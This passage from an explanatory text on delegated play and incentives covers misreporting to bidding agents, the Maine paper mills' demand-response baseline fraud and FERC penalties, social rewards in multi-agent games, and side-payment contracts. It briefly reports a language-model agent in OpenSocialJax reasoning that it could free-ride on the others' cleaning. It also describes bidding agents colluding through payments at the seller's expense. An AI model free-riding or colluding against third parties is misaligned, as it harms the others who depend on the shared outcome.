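The argument compares a distortion's direct effect, through the player's own behaviour, with its indirect effect, through the opponent's response. If the player already maximises its true payoff, a small change in its own behaviour barely lowers that payoff, because the payoff curve is flat at its maximum. The effect of the opponent's response is usually not negligible, because the opponent is not maximising that player's payoff. In the Cournot duopoly, a firm that understates its cost by 0.01 loses about 0.00004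 through its own overproduction and gains about 0.00058 because the rival produces less.

If making an agent slightly altruistic helps its owner, making it slightly spiteful usually hurts. Which of the two helps depends on the game, as it did for managers. A distortion that benefits an individual does not necessarily benefit the population. In the duopoly, both firms ended up poorer once both had false goals.

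The proof assumes that players observe each other's preferences perfectly. For noisy observation, Heifetz and colleagues give only examples in which distortions can survive, because such games often have many equilibria that lead to contradictory conclusions. Repeated interaction between learning agents is one way to avoid assuming perfect observation, since an agent can respond to a rival's behaviour without observing its preferences.

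### Misreporting to a bidding agent

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that bidders in a second-price auction, the single-item case of VCG, may have a reason to lie to their own bidding software, even though they have no reason to lie to the auctioneer.

Suppose two users value an item at 1 and 0.5, and their agents bid for identical items in a long series of second-price auctions. Each agent uses a standard algorithm called *multiplicative weights*, which gradually shifts towards bids that would have earned more in earlier rounds. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. From then on, the second agent earns zero whatever it bids, so it stops adjusting and keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5. The first agent pays the second agent's bid in each round, which averaged about 0.27 in the simulation. If both agents had bid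 their users' true values, the price would have been 0.5.

A user who values the item at 0.4 can exploit this. If she declares 0.4 against a rival who declares 0.5, her agent loses. If she declares 1, it wins at an average price of about 0.27, and she gains about 0.13 per auction. Her agent, using the declared value of 1, would report a gain of 0.73. Total welfare falls by 0.1 per auction, because the item goes to the user who values it less.

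This outcome can last because the rival would have to declare more than 1 to win the items back. The average price is at least about half of the losing declaration, so the rival would then pay at least about 0.5 per item, which is all an item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan find many such equilibria and no obvious way to predict which one users would reach.

The result is different in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. With declared values of 1 and 0.5, the first agent has a reason to lower its bid, because doing so lowers the price. But if it bids much below 0.5, the second agent can profit by outbidding it, so the winning bid stays near 0.5. The user who values the item at 0.4 would now lose about 0.1 per auction by declaring 1, so she does better to tell her agent the truth. The first-price auction therefore gives users a reason to be honest with their agents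 even though it encourages bidders to understate their values, whereas the second-price auction rewards truthful bids but gives users a reason to lie to their agents.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two agents that rarely choose bids that have done poorly on average, provided the agents' average behaviour stabilises. The condition on how the agents choose bids is necessary because some other regret-minimising agents could settle on much lower prices. The second-price result may also be weaker in practice, because real advertising auctions have many bidders whose values vary, which should reduce the auctioneer's loss. Kolumbus and Nisan think the loss could still be substantial.

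Truthfulness in first-price auctions doesn't extend to auctions for several items. Suppose two advertisers each value a click at 1 and bid for two advertising slots, one of which gets twice as many clicks as the other. Each pays their own bid per click. In the equilibrium that Kolumbus and Nisan find with the help of simulations, one advertiser declares a very high value and the other declares about 0.54. Together they keep 89% of the value of the slots, compared with 69% when both are truthful. Total welfare is the same in both cases, since the advertisers value clicks equally and both slots are filled, so their whole gain comes from the auctioneer. Each advertiser would prefer to be the one who declares the very high value, but if both do, both lose money.

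### Lying to correct an agent's mistakes

Some agents follow a fixed rule that turns each report into an action, rather than learning during the auction. Dube (2026) shows in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* how much a user can gain by misreporting to such an agent when the other agents' rules are also fixed. The user controls only the report, so the most they can gain by lying is the payoff from the best action that any report can produce, minus the payoff from the action that an honest report produces. Dube calls this difference the agent's *within-range regret*. An honest report is the user's best choice exactly when this difference is zero.

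The identity follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that the agent's rule matters as much as the auction's. Suppose an agent bids whatever value its user reports. In a second-price auction, bidding the true value is optimal, so the user should be honest. In a first-price auction, an honest report earns nothing, because the user pays the item's full value whenever the agent wins. If the item is worth 0.8 and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best bid is 0.4, which wins 40% of the time and saves 0.4 on each win, for an average gain of 0.16. The agent will bid 0.4 only if the user reports 0.4 instead of the true 0.8.

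Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite for learning agents. In first-price auctions, their agents lower their bids without being told to, so users don't need to lie to them to avoid overpaying.

Owners in the Cournot duopoly have a different reason to lie from the bidder in the first-price auction. When both firms are truthful, each agent's output of 1/6 is the best response to the other's, so its regret is zero when the rival's output is held fixed. The owner of one firm can still gain 1/288 by declaring a cost of 3/8, because the rival's agent then changes its output. An agent that chose better bids would remove the first-price bidder's reason to lie, but the firms' agents already choose the best output against what they face, so improving them would not remove the owners' reason.

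## Electricity customers paid against a baseline they can raise

Electricity is expensive to produce when demand peaks, but many customers pay a price that doesn't rise at those times, so they have little reason to use less. Grid operators therefore pay some customers to cut back, an arrangement called *demand response*. An operator can't observe what a customer would have used without the payment, so it usually estimates this from the customer's past use. It then pays for the difference between this estimate, called the *baseline*, and the customer's metered use.

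A customer can therefore raise the payment it receives by using more power while the operator is setting the baseline. To do this, it has to change what its meter records, which can waste fuel, whereas an advertiser can lie to a bidding program just by typing in a false number.

### Measured and true savings

An operator pays for the measured saving, but only the true saving relieves the grid:

- measured saving = baseline − metered use
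- true saving = use without the payment − metered use

Suppose a paper mill needs 30 megawatts (MW) and its own generator supplies 20 MW, so it normally draws 10 MW from the grid. The grid operator sets the mill's baseline from its draw on the first five weekdays of the programme. On those days the mill idles its generator and draws 30 MW. It then restarts the generator and returns to 10 MW, and the operator pays it for a "reduction" of 20 MW on each of the next 120 weekdays.

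Suppose grid power costs $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to produce and sells for the same price, while the mill's generator costs $60 per MWh to run. Idling the generator for five days replaces 1,100 MWh of its output with grid power that costs $40 more per MWh to produce, which wastes $44,000.

| Compared with no programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Measured saving | 26,400 MWh |
| True saving | 0 MWh |
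| Payment from other customers to the mill | $2,640,000 |
| Extra cost of power in the first five days | $44,000 |
| Mill's net gain | $2,596,000 |
| Change in total welfare | −$44,000 |

Total welfare, measured in true payoffs, has fallen by $44,000, although an analyst who trusted the baseline would credit the programme with saving $2.64 million worth of power. The payment is a transfer from other customers, who lose 60 times as much as the group as a whole. The total loss would be larger if the operator relied on the missing 20 MW and had to find replacement power at short notice.

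The mill has a strong incentive to do this because it pays for the false baseline only once. Each extra megawatt costs it $40 an hour for five days, then earns $100 an hour for as long as the baseline lasts, so the mill recovers its costs after two days of payments.

### Two paper mills in Maine

Two mills used this method in 2007. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, let large customers offer to reduce their use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the next working day. If the market price was high enough for the operator to accept an offer, it paid the customer that price for the reduction. A customer's baseline began as its average grid use over five working days and then moved with later use, excluding days with an accepted offer.

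This exception protects honest customers. Without it, if a mill really cut its draw from 10 MW to 6 MW every day, its baseline would fall towards 6 MW and its payments would disappear. But it protects a false baseline equally well. Offers could be as low as $50 per MWh, and the market price was almost always higher, so a customer who offered at $50 every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely.

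The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, investigated Rumford Paper. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the company usually met nearly all of its 95 MW demand with its own generator. For five working days in late July 2007, it cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW during programme hours and bought replacement power for about $120,000. It then ran the mill and the generator as before. Over the next six months, ISO New England paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened and spread the cost across the region's electricity customers. Rumford received $2.84 million, and the rest went to two intermediaries.

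The mill presumably saved some fuel while its generator ran below normal, so the waste was probably less than $120,000. As in the invented example, nearly all of the money was a transfer.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue describes the same method on a smaller scale. Lincoln ran a generator 3 MW below its usual output for five days, at a cost of about $10,000. It confirmed with the company that had enrolled it that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. ISO New England paid $445,901 for Lincoln's supposed reductions, and Lincoln received $379,016 of that. Seven of Lincoln's daily offers failed, five because it missed the deadline, and by February 2008 its baseline had fallen from 19.4 MW to 17.7 MW.

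### What the companies argued

Lincoln agreed that it had turned the generator down, but denied that this was fraud. It argued that no rule defined normal use or told customers how to treat their own generators. ISO New England had Lincoln's meter readings and had never objected. Lincoln also argued that its generator was already a form of demand response, since it reduced what the mill took from the grid. On this view, the right baseline was what the mill would draw with the generator off.

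The generator relieved the grid, but it would have done so without the programme, so the payments bought no additional relief. FERC answered that a customer setting its baseline just had to operate as usual. It found no legitimate purpose for turning the generator down only in the hours that set the baseline, since Lincoln's own power was cheaper than power from the grid. It also held that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule, and that a weakness in the programme didn't excuse exploiting it.

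FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services, the consultancy that designed Rumford's plan, summarises the consultancy's defence. It challenged anyone to define a normal baseline for a mill whose purchases from the grid varied from hour to hour. For a customer like that, even a baseline measured honestly will often be wrong. But on each of the five days, Rumford's draw rose to between 30 and 45 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and fell back to between 5 and 10 MW at 6 p.m., which follows the measurement hours too closely for ordinary variation to explain.

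The consultancy also pointed out that nuclear plants receive capacity payments even though they would run anyway. FERC's enforcement staff replied that capacity payments buy a commitment to be available, whereas this programme paid for actual reductions.

### Penalties that shrank

In August 2013, FERC fined Lincoln $5 million and the consultancy Competitive Energy Services $7.5 million, and ordered both to return what they had received. It also fined the consultancy's managing member, Richard Silkman, $1.25 million (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program*, 2013).

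Lincoln didn't pay, so FERC went to court. Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in 2015 while the case was pending. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) gave FERC bankruptcy claims for the full amounts, but acknowledged that Lincoln probably couldn't pay them. The consultancy and Silkman settled in November 2020, more than thirteen years after the events. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists penalties of $708,159 and $600,000, plus the return of the consultancy's $166,841.

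Rumford had settled in March 2013, agreeing to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million it had received. Because Rumford was also bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million for the penalty and repayment together, only $200,000 more than the repayment alone. Both mills admitted the facts in their settlements but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

The final payment would do little to deter a similar plan. After spending $120,000 on replacement power, Rumford gained about $2.72 million. A company that expected to pay $3.04 million if caught would profit on average unless its chance of being caught exceeded about 89%. With the full $10 million penalty, a 21% chance would make the plan unprofitable. This calculation ignores legal costs and damage to the company's reputation.

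### Newer cases about savings that never happened

Recent cases include other ways to collect money for reductions that nobody makes. In its *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), FERC found that the company Ketchup Caddy and its owner, Philip Mango, had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge or consent. The registrations were with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The scheme didn't depend on raising a baseline, because customers who didn't know about the programme would not change their use in response to it. Utility Dive reports that the company took customer data from a utility's website. FERC ordered the company to pay a penalty of $25 million, and Mango to pay $1.5 million and return $506,502.

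In January 2025, the demand response company Voltus and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, settled an investigation into the registration of resources with MISO. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) required Voltus to return $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty, and Dixon to pay $1 million. They neither admitted nor denied the alleged violations.

In the largest case, American Efficient sold energy-efficiency savings in capacity markets run by MISO and by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. In April 2026, FERC found that the company had collected payments for a project that didn't reduce energy use. It ordered the company, its subsidiaries and its parent companies to return about $410 million and pay a penalty of $722 million. This dispute is also about how claimed savings compare with what would have happened anyway, but it doesn't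 involve the company's own electricity use.

American Efficient denies wrongdoing (E&E News, *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*). It filed for bankruptcy in July 2026 (Sorg 2026, *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*). FERC's findings are not final, because a company can refuse to pay and force FERC to sue, and a court then decides the facts afresh, with a jury if necessary (Steptoe, *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional Right to Trial by Jury*). FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025*, which has entries up to November 2026, still lists the American Efficient and Ketchup Caddy penalties as pending.

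### Repairs to the New England programme

In February 2008, ISO New England tied its programme's minimum offer to fuel prices, which raised the minimum from $50 to $121 per MWh within days. The change was meant to make offers fail more often, so that baselines would adjust to actual use. ISO New England accepted no more offers from Lincoln after 7 February, and Rumford stopped making offers.

The operator could make this change quickly, whereas it estimated that a new baseline method might take from several months to more than a year. But the higher minimum also excluded honest customers when the market price was between $50 and $121, even if they would have cut their use for that price. A new customer could still inflate its first baseline, though the inflated baseline would probably not last as long.

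Operators can also penalize customers who fail to deliver the reductions they promise. The mill in the invented example avoids these penalties because it appears to deliver its full 20 MW every day. Tougher penalties may also discourage honest customers. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*, reports that two FERC commissioners asked for monitoring in case MISO's new rules drove out resources that perform well.

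### Baselines that customers can't raise for free

Other proposals address the incentive itself. A customer's payment is

price × baseline − price × metered use

The second term rewards the customer for using less. The first term doesn't harm incentives if the customer can't influence it, just as an agent can't influence the term *h* in its VCG payment. An operator can therefore base the first term on other people's electricity use, calculate it from outside data, or make the customer pay for it.

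With a *control group*, the operator asks a randomly chosen group of enrolled households to save power, then compares their average use with that of the other enrolled households during the same hours. A household that wasted power beforehand would not raise its group's measured saving. If it wasted power while in a control group of 1,000, it would raise that group's average by only a thousandth of the waste.

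The comparison needs many households. Suppose use varies between households with a standard deviation of 1.5 kilowatts (kW), and the true saving is 0.2 kW per household. With 1,000 households in each group, the standard error of the measured saving is 1.5 × √(2/1000), or about 0.07 kW. With 100 in each group, it is about 0.21 kW, which is larger than the saving. The operator also gives up whatever the control group would have saved. Even a precise average doesn't show which households responded. Paying each household for using less than the control group would reward small households even if they saved nothing. A large paper mill may have no comparable mills to form a control group.

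The operator could instead calculate a baseline from outside data, such as the weather, the size of a building or the typical use of similar factories. The customer can't raise this baseline, but it may be far from the customer's normal use. Suppose the operator gives every mill a baseline of 10 MW because similar mills draw that much on average. A mill that normally draws 6 MW gets paid for 4 MW without doing anything. A mill that normally draws 14 MW and could easily save 3 MW would still be above its baseline, so it would earn nothing and probably stay out. The errors could cancel out if every mill had to take part, but when participation is voluntary, the mills with baselines above their normal use are the most likely to join, so the operator overpays on average.

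The third approach makes customers buy their baseline first. The mill in the invented example could still claim a baseline of 30 MW, but it would have to pay for all 30 MW in advance and could then resell the 20 MW it didn't use. If the advance price equals the average market price, the extra 20 MW earn nothing on average. The mill gains when the market price is higher than the advance price and loses when it is lower. The operator no longer needs to know what the mill would have used, because the mill resells only power it has bought.

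Buying first also corrects an incentive to save power that can be too strong even when the customer hasn't inflated its baseline. Suppose a customer pays $60 per MWh for power, and the operator pays it $100 for each MWh it doesn't use. Saving 1 MWh is worth $160 to the customer. It might give up something worth $150 to save power that costs only $100 to produce, which lowers total welfare by $50. A customer that has already bought the power would gain only the $100 resale price by saving it, so it would keep using it.

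The drawback is that customers must predict their needs and bear more risk. A mill that has bought 10 MW but needs 12 MW when power costs $500 per MWh must pay an extra $1,000 an hour. Households and small firms may prefer not to take part. The operator must also set the advance price carefully. If customers could buy unlimited power in advance at $60 and resell it at $100, they would order far more than they needed. The operator could limit each customer's order to its past use, but customers would again have a reason to use extra power beforehand to raise their limit.

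## Learning agents with social rewards and payments to each other

A grid operator pays customers to use less power because their restraint helps everyone else on the grid. Agents that share a resource sometimes don't need an operator. Their designer can give them *social rewards*, which depend on how the other agents are doing, or the agents can pay each other. A social reward adds a term to an agent's objective. A payment is a transfer between agents, and a self-interested agent may use it to exploit the others instead of helping the group.

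### Harvest and Cleanup

Researchers often test these ideas in two simple video games, in which agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. One of them, Harvest, works like the orchard described earlier, where a patch regrows more slowly the fewer apples remain. In the version used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), a collected apple has a 5% chance of reappearing at each step if at least three apples remain within two squares of its spot, 2% if two remain, and 0.5% if one remains. If none remain, nothing regrows there until the game restarts after 1,000 steps.

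In Cleanup, the apples depend on a water source that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. The game starts with waste just above this level, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent would rather stay among the apples while others clean, but if they all stay, no apples grow.

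Agents can also attack each other. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses an earlier version of Harvest, in which an agent can fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps. In Hughes and colleagues' games, the beam instead subtracts 50 from its target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it. No other agent receives what they lose, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by as much as 51 apples provide.

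### Four measures of how a group is doing

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures, because no single number describes a group whose members have different interests. Suppose *N* agents play for *T* steps and agent *i* collects a total reward of *Rᵢ*. Averaged over many games, the measures are:

- efficiency = Σᵢ *Rᵢ* / *T*
- equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (2*N* · Σᵢ *Rᵢ*)
- sustainability = Σᵢ *tᵢ* / *N*, where *tᵢ* is the average step at which agent *i* collects a reward
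- peace = (*NT* − total steps that agents spend removed from the game) / *T*

Efficiency is total welfare per step. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/*N* if one of the *N* agents collects everything. Sustainability is about 500 if the agents pick apples steadily for 1,000 steps and about 100 if they strip the orchard in the first 200. Peace is the average number of agents in play. The equality formula is designed for positive rewards, so it can give meaningless values when fines push the total close to zero or below.

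The measures can move in opposite directions. Perolat and colleagues' agents began by moving at random, which left plenty of apples to regrow. After about 900 games, they had become good enough at finding apples to strip the orchard early in each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as much as when they moved at random. From about the 1,500th game, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their starting levels, while peace declined. The agents had learned to remove their rivals, so fewer of them were picking at any one time.

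High efficiency is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, that agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others.

### Agents that dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues tried to produce cooperation by changing the rewards. They trained groups of five agents, each of which learned independently from this altered reward:

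*uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) · Σⱼ max(*eⱼ* − *eᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σⱼ max(*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*, 0)

Here *rᵢ* is the agent's original reward, and *eᵢ* is a running total of its recent rewards in which older ones count for less. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two terms to envy and guilt. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a similar formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games.

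The strongest results came from α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Suppose one of the five agents eats an apple when nobody has eaten for a while. With guilt alone, its altered reward is 0.95 instead of 1. With envy alone, it gets 1, but each of the other four gets −1.25, so the altered rewards add up to −4 even though the group has gained an apple. The pursued total is therefore lower than the true total, whereas in the altruistic prisoner's dilemma it was higher. Hughes and colleagues avoided both errors by training the agents on the altered rewards and scoring them on the original ones, which count only apples and fines.

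Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt raised the group's total reward considerably, and two of the five agents regularly cleaned. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to close the gap in rewards, since it creates apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent that stays in the orchard doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Envy brought a much larger one, and a single envious agent was enough, because it fined the others when they took too much. However, the fines used up a large part of the gain, so counting only the apples would overstate the improvement in welfare.

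Hughes and colleagues also found that delaying the guilt or envy signal removed its benefit. The consequences of overharvesting reach an agent much later, and it may never learn to connect them with its actions. The signal penalises the agent at once, which helps it learn not to overharvest.

Hughes and colleagues also tested the agents in three small games for two players, and these show that a dislike of inequality has no fixed effect on welfare:

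- In one game, the better-off agent could create extra apples for the other at no cost to itself. Guilty agents did this much more often than selfish ones, which raised the total.
- In another, it could hand over all the apples it hadn't yet eaten. Guilty agents did this too, and the total stayed the same.
- In the last, the worse-off agent could destroy the other's uneaten apples. Envious agents did so although they gained no apples by it, and the total fell.

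### Social rewards in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have shown that inequity aversion is not a reliable solution. In a four-agent version of Cleanup in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), both selfish and inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively. Agents that each received the group's total reward learned to keep the apples growing, but the outcome was efficient but unequal, as one agent did most of the cleaning while another monopolised the apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) therefore combine concern for others with concern for how evenly the rewards are spread.

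Another limitation is that Hughes and colleagues' agents could see each other's recent rewards, which separate owners might want to keep private. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent instead learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what another agent observes to estimate how well that agent is doing. The estimate can only be good if the two agents value the same things.

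*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses language models to write the programs that control the agents in these games, and still uses Perolat and colleagues' measures. It optimises the programs for the group as a whole, as in the teams whose designer sets one global objective. The agents' cooperation is therefore not evidence that a self-interested owner would leave its agent's program unchanged.

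*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests agents that pursue only their own rewards. It finds that frontier models show promise in its versions of both kinds of dilemma, but none fully resolves either. One agent in a group of five noted that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested. The paper measures such free-riding by the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ*sᵢ*², where *sᵢ* is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. This number is 5 if all five clean equally, and about 1.5 if one agent does 80% of the cleaning and the others do 5% each.

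### Handing over part of the payoff

A designer who controls every agent can install a social reward, but separate owners have less reason to accept one, since an agent with a guilt penalty may earn its owner less. Willis and colleagues therefore consider agents that commit, before play begins, to hand over a fixed share of what they earn. The table shows the effect on Anna and Ben's prisoner's dilemma.

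| Choices (Anna, Ben) | Original payoffs | Each hands over 25% | Each hands over 30% | Total in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 | 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 2.8, 1.2 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

At a 25% share, Anna gets the same whether she cooperates or defects, so cooperation is only weakly dominant. At any higher share, it is strictly dominant. At 30%, for example, defecting raises her own payoff by 1, of which she keeps 0.7, but lowers Ben's by 3, of which she would have received 0.9.

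The transfers leave the totals unchanged, and the payoffs after the transfers are what each player actually receives, unlike the altruistic payoffs. The agreement also raises each player's earnings from 1 to 3.

In larger groups, the required share depends on who helps whom. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can either gain 1 by defecting or give 3 to the next player by cooperating. If each player splits the share equally between the other two, everyone must give up at least 40% of their reward, half of which goes to a player who did nothing for them. If each player instead gives the whole share to the player who helps them, 25% is enough.

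The difference grows with the size of the group. By the same arithmetic, ten players who divide their transfers equally must each hand over at least 75%, while ten who pay only the player who helps them still need to hand over only 25%. In the three-player version where cooperation gives 1.5 to each of the others, targeting transfers doesn't lower the required share from 40%, because every player has to influence both of the others.

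Willis and colleagues assume that the players can make binding commitments and that they all value the payoff equally.

### Contracts that any agent can refuse

Payments can also depend on what the agents do. In Anna and Ben's game, suppose a player who defects alone must pay the other 2, which leaves each with 2. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Cooperation is strictly dominant, so in equilibrium both cooperate and nobody pays. Such a contract requires a record of the players' actions, while handing over a share of payoffs requires only a record of earnings.

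In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents make contracts of this kind. One agent proposes a set of payments that always add up to zero, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept. In Cleanup, an agent might offer to pay for every square of waste that another removes. The paying agent gains because the extra apples it eats are worth more than the payments. A voluntary gift after the cleaning wouldn't work as well, since by then a self-interested agent has no reason to give it.

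Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the whole game and write sufficiently detailed contracts, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* has the highest possible total welfare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. The agent proposing a contract wants total welfare to be as large as possible because the others will accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as having none, and the proposer can keep everything above that level.

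The drawback is that the proposer takes the entire gain. Without a contract, Anna and Ben would get 1 each. If Anna is the proposer, she can add a signing fee of 2 to the contract above. Ben then earns 3 from cooperating and pays her 2, so he still ends up with 1, while Anna gets 5. Christoffersen and colleagues note that this doesn't matter in a fleet of robots with a common goal, but is clearly unfair in other settings.

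The experiments covered contracts with two, four and eight agents in several games, including Harvest and Cleanup. Agents trained with a method designed for contracts did about as well as a single learner that controlled all of them, or better. They could do better because the single learner had to learn everyone's actions at once with a fixed amount of training, so it may not have found the best outcome.

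### Promises that undo each other

The result for contracts depends on who may make offers. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let all the players simultaneously make binding promises of payments, which can depend on everything the players do. Nobody can veto a promise, but its recipient can cancel it by promising to pay the same amount back. Jackson and Wilkie show that two players often can't reach the best outcome this way, even with full information and free contracts. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that players in those conditions would reach it.

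In their example, two neighbours, Eva and Finn, can each contribute to a public good. A contribution costs 5. The first is worth 4 to each neighbour, and the second is worth another 3 to each. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one contributes, that neighbour gets −1 and the other gets 4.

Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Then neither gains by holding back, so both contributing is an equilibrium with a total of 4. But Eva can do better by promising Finn slightly more than 1 for every contribution, whether it is his or hers. If Finn contributes, she gets almost 3 by holding back and less than 2 by contributing. Finn can see that she will hold back, but he still contributes because her payment slightly exceeds his loss of 1. The total falls from 4 to 3, but Eva's share rises from 2 to almost 3.

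Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most the player could secure if nobody else made promises. Here it is 3 for each neighbour. A player can always cancel the other's promises and then make the promises that secure the solo payoff, so any stable arrangement must give each neighbour at least 3. Together they would need at least 6, but the best possible total is 4.

In Anna and Ben's game, the solo payoffs are also 3, but each player gets exactly 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperation can therefore last, for instance if each promises to pay the other 1 as a penalty for defecting alone. Each player ranks the outcomes in the same order in both games, so whether promises can sustain cooperation depends on the size of the payoffs.

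Promises can even spoil an outcome that players would have reached without them. Suppose two players must choose the same one of three plans, or both get nothing. The first plan gives each player 2. The second gives 3 to one player and nothing to the other, and the third does the reverse. Both players choosing the first plan is an equilibrium without promises. But if promises are allowed, either player could secure almost 3 by promising the other a small payment for choosing the plan that favours the promiser, so the fair and efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

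Commitments are harder to cancel when there are three or more players. Suppose Anna promises a large sum to each of two others if she defects. To cancel her commitment, one of them would have to promise to pay back both sums despite receiving only one. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party who has no stake in the game and holds their deposits. The result assumes that players don't team up, since the other players together could still undo Anna's promise.

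Contracts between learning agents avoid the two-player problem because only one agent makes an offer and nobody can add promises afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that contracts ruling out further contracts would help. The order of offers may also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient equilibria of a certain type than players who make offers simultaneously.

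### When one player's payments help everyone

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, again study users who leave their decisions to regret-minimising agents. Each user now chooses a payment policy for their agent instead of giving it a false goal. The policy sets how much the agent pays the others after each round, depending on what everyone did.

Kolumbus and colleagues work out when a user can profit by paying the other agents to reach the outcome with the highest total welfare. At least one user can do so if that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium and the agents have settled on something worse. The payments have to steer the agents there, but once they arrive, none of them gains by leaving, so the long-run cost is close to zero. Since total welfare rises, at least one user's payoff must rise too, and that user has a reason to make the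 payments.

If the best outcome isn't an equilibrium, the user must keep paying the others to stay. Each of them has to get as much as they could by deviating from it. The payments are profitable exactly when

gain in total welfare > Σ (best payoff from deviating − current payoff)

where the sum runs over everyone except the user who pays. In Anna and Ben's game, mutual cooperation would raise the total by 4. Ben could get 4 by deviating from it and currently gets 1, a difference of 3. Since 4 is more than 3, Anna gains by paying. She gives Ben 1 per round to cooperate and keeps 2, which is twice what she gets when both defect. For Eva and Finn, both sides of the condition equal 4, so the payer would gain nothing.

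But a payment that is profitable and raises total welfare may not be the most profitable one. The table compares the two games, ignoring the tiny extra amount that breaks ties.

| | Anna and Ben | Eva and Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Total without payments | 2 | 0 |
| Payer's payoff without payments | 1 | 0 |
| Payer's payoff from buying mutual cooperation | 2 | 0 |
| Total with mutual cooperation | 6 | 4 |
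| Payer's payoff from buying the other's cooperation and defecting | 3 | 3 |
| Total if only the other cooperates | 4 | 3 |

In both games, a payer acting alone does best by paying the other player to cooperate while continuing to defect itself. Total welfare still rises, but by less than it could.

The total payoff can also depend on who pays. In one of Kolumbus and colleagues' examples, both players get 1/3 if they both defect. Player 1 gets 2 by defecting while player 2 cooperates, but player 2 gets 1 when the roles are reversed. Either player can profit by paying the other slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate. The total rises from 2/3 to 2 if player 1 pays, and to 1 if player 2 does.

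With only two players, neither can end up worse off in an equilibrium with payments than without them, because each can cancel the other's payments and return to the original game. Payments can still harm others, however. In auctions, the bidders' agents can use them to collude at the seller's expense.

Suppose two users value an item at 1 and 0.5. In a second-price auction, the higher-value user can have their agent bid 1 and pay the other agent a tiny amount for bidding zero. The price drops to zero, and the higher-value user keeps almost the whole value of the item. Total welfare doesn't change, since the item still goes to the same user, but the seller earns nothing.

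First-price auctions give users a reason to be honest with their agents, but they don't prevent this kind of collusion. Without payments, the price settles near 0.5. If only the higher-value user makes payments, that user's best policy in Kolumbus and colleagues' analysis is to pay the other agent 0.25 whenever it bids zero. The higher-value user's average gain then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the other's rises from 0 to 0.25. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. Total welfare falls by 0.09 per item because the lower-value user wins about 18% of the auctions.

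## Agents on a network that change how much they value each other

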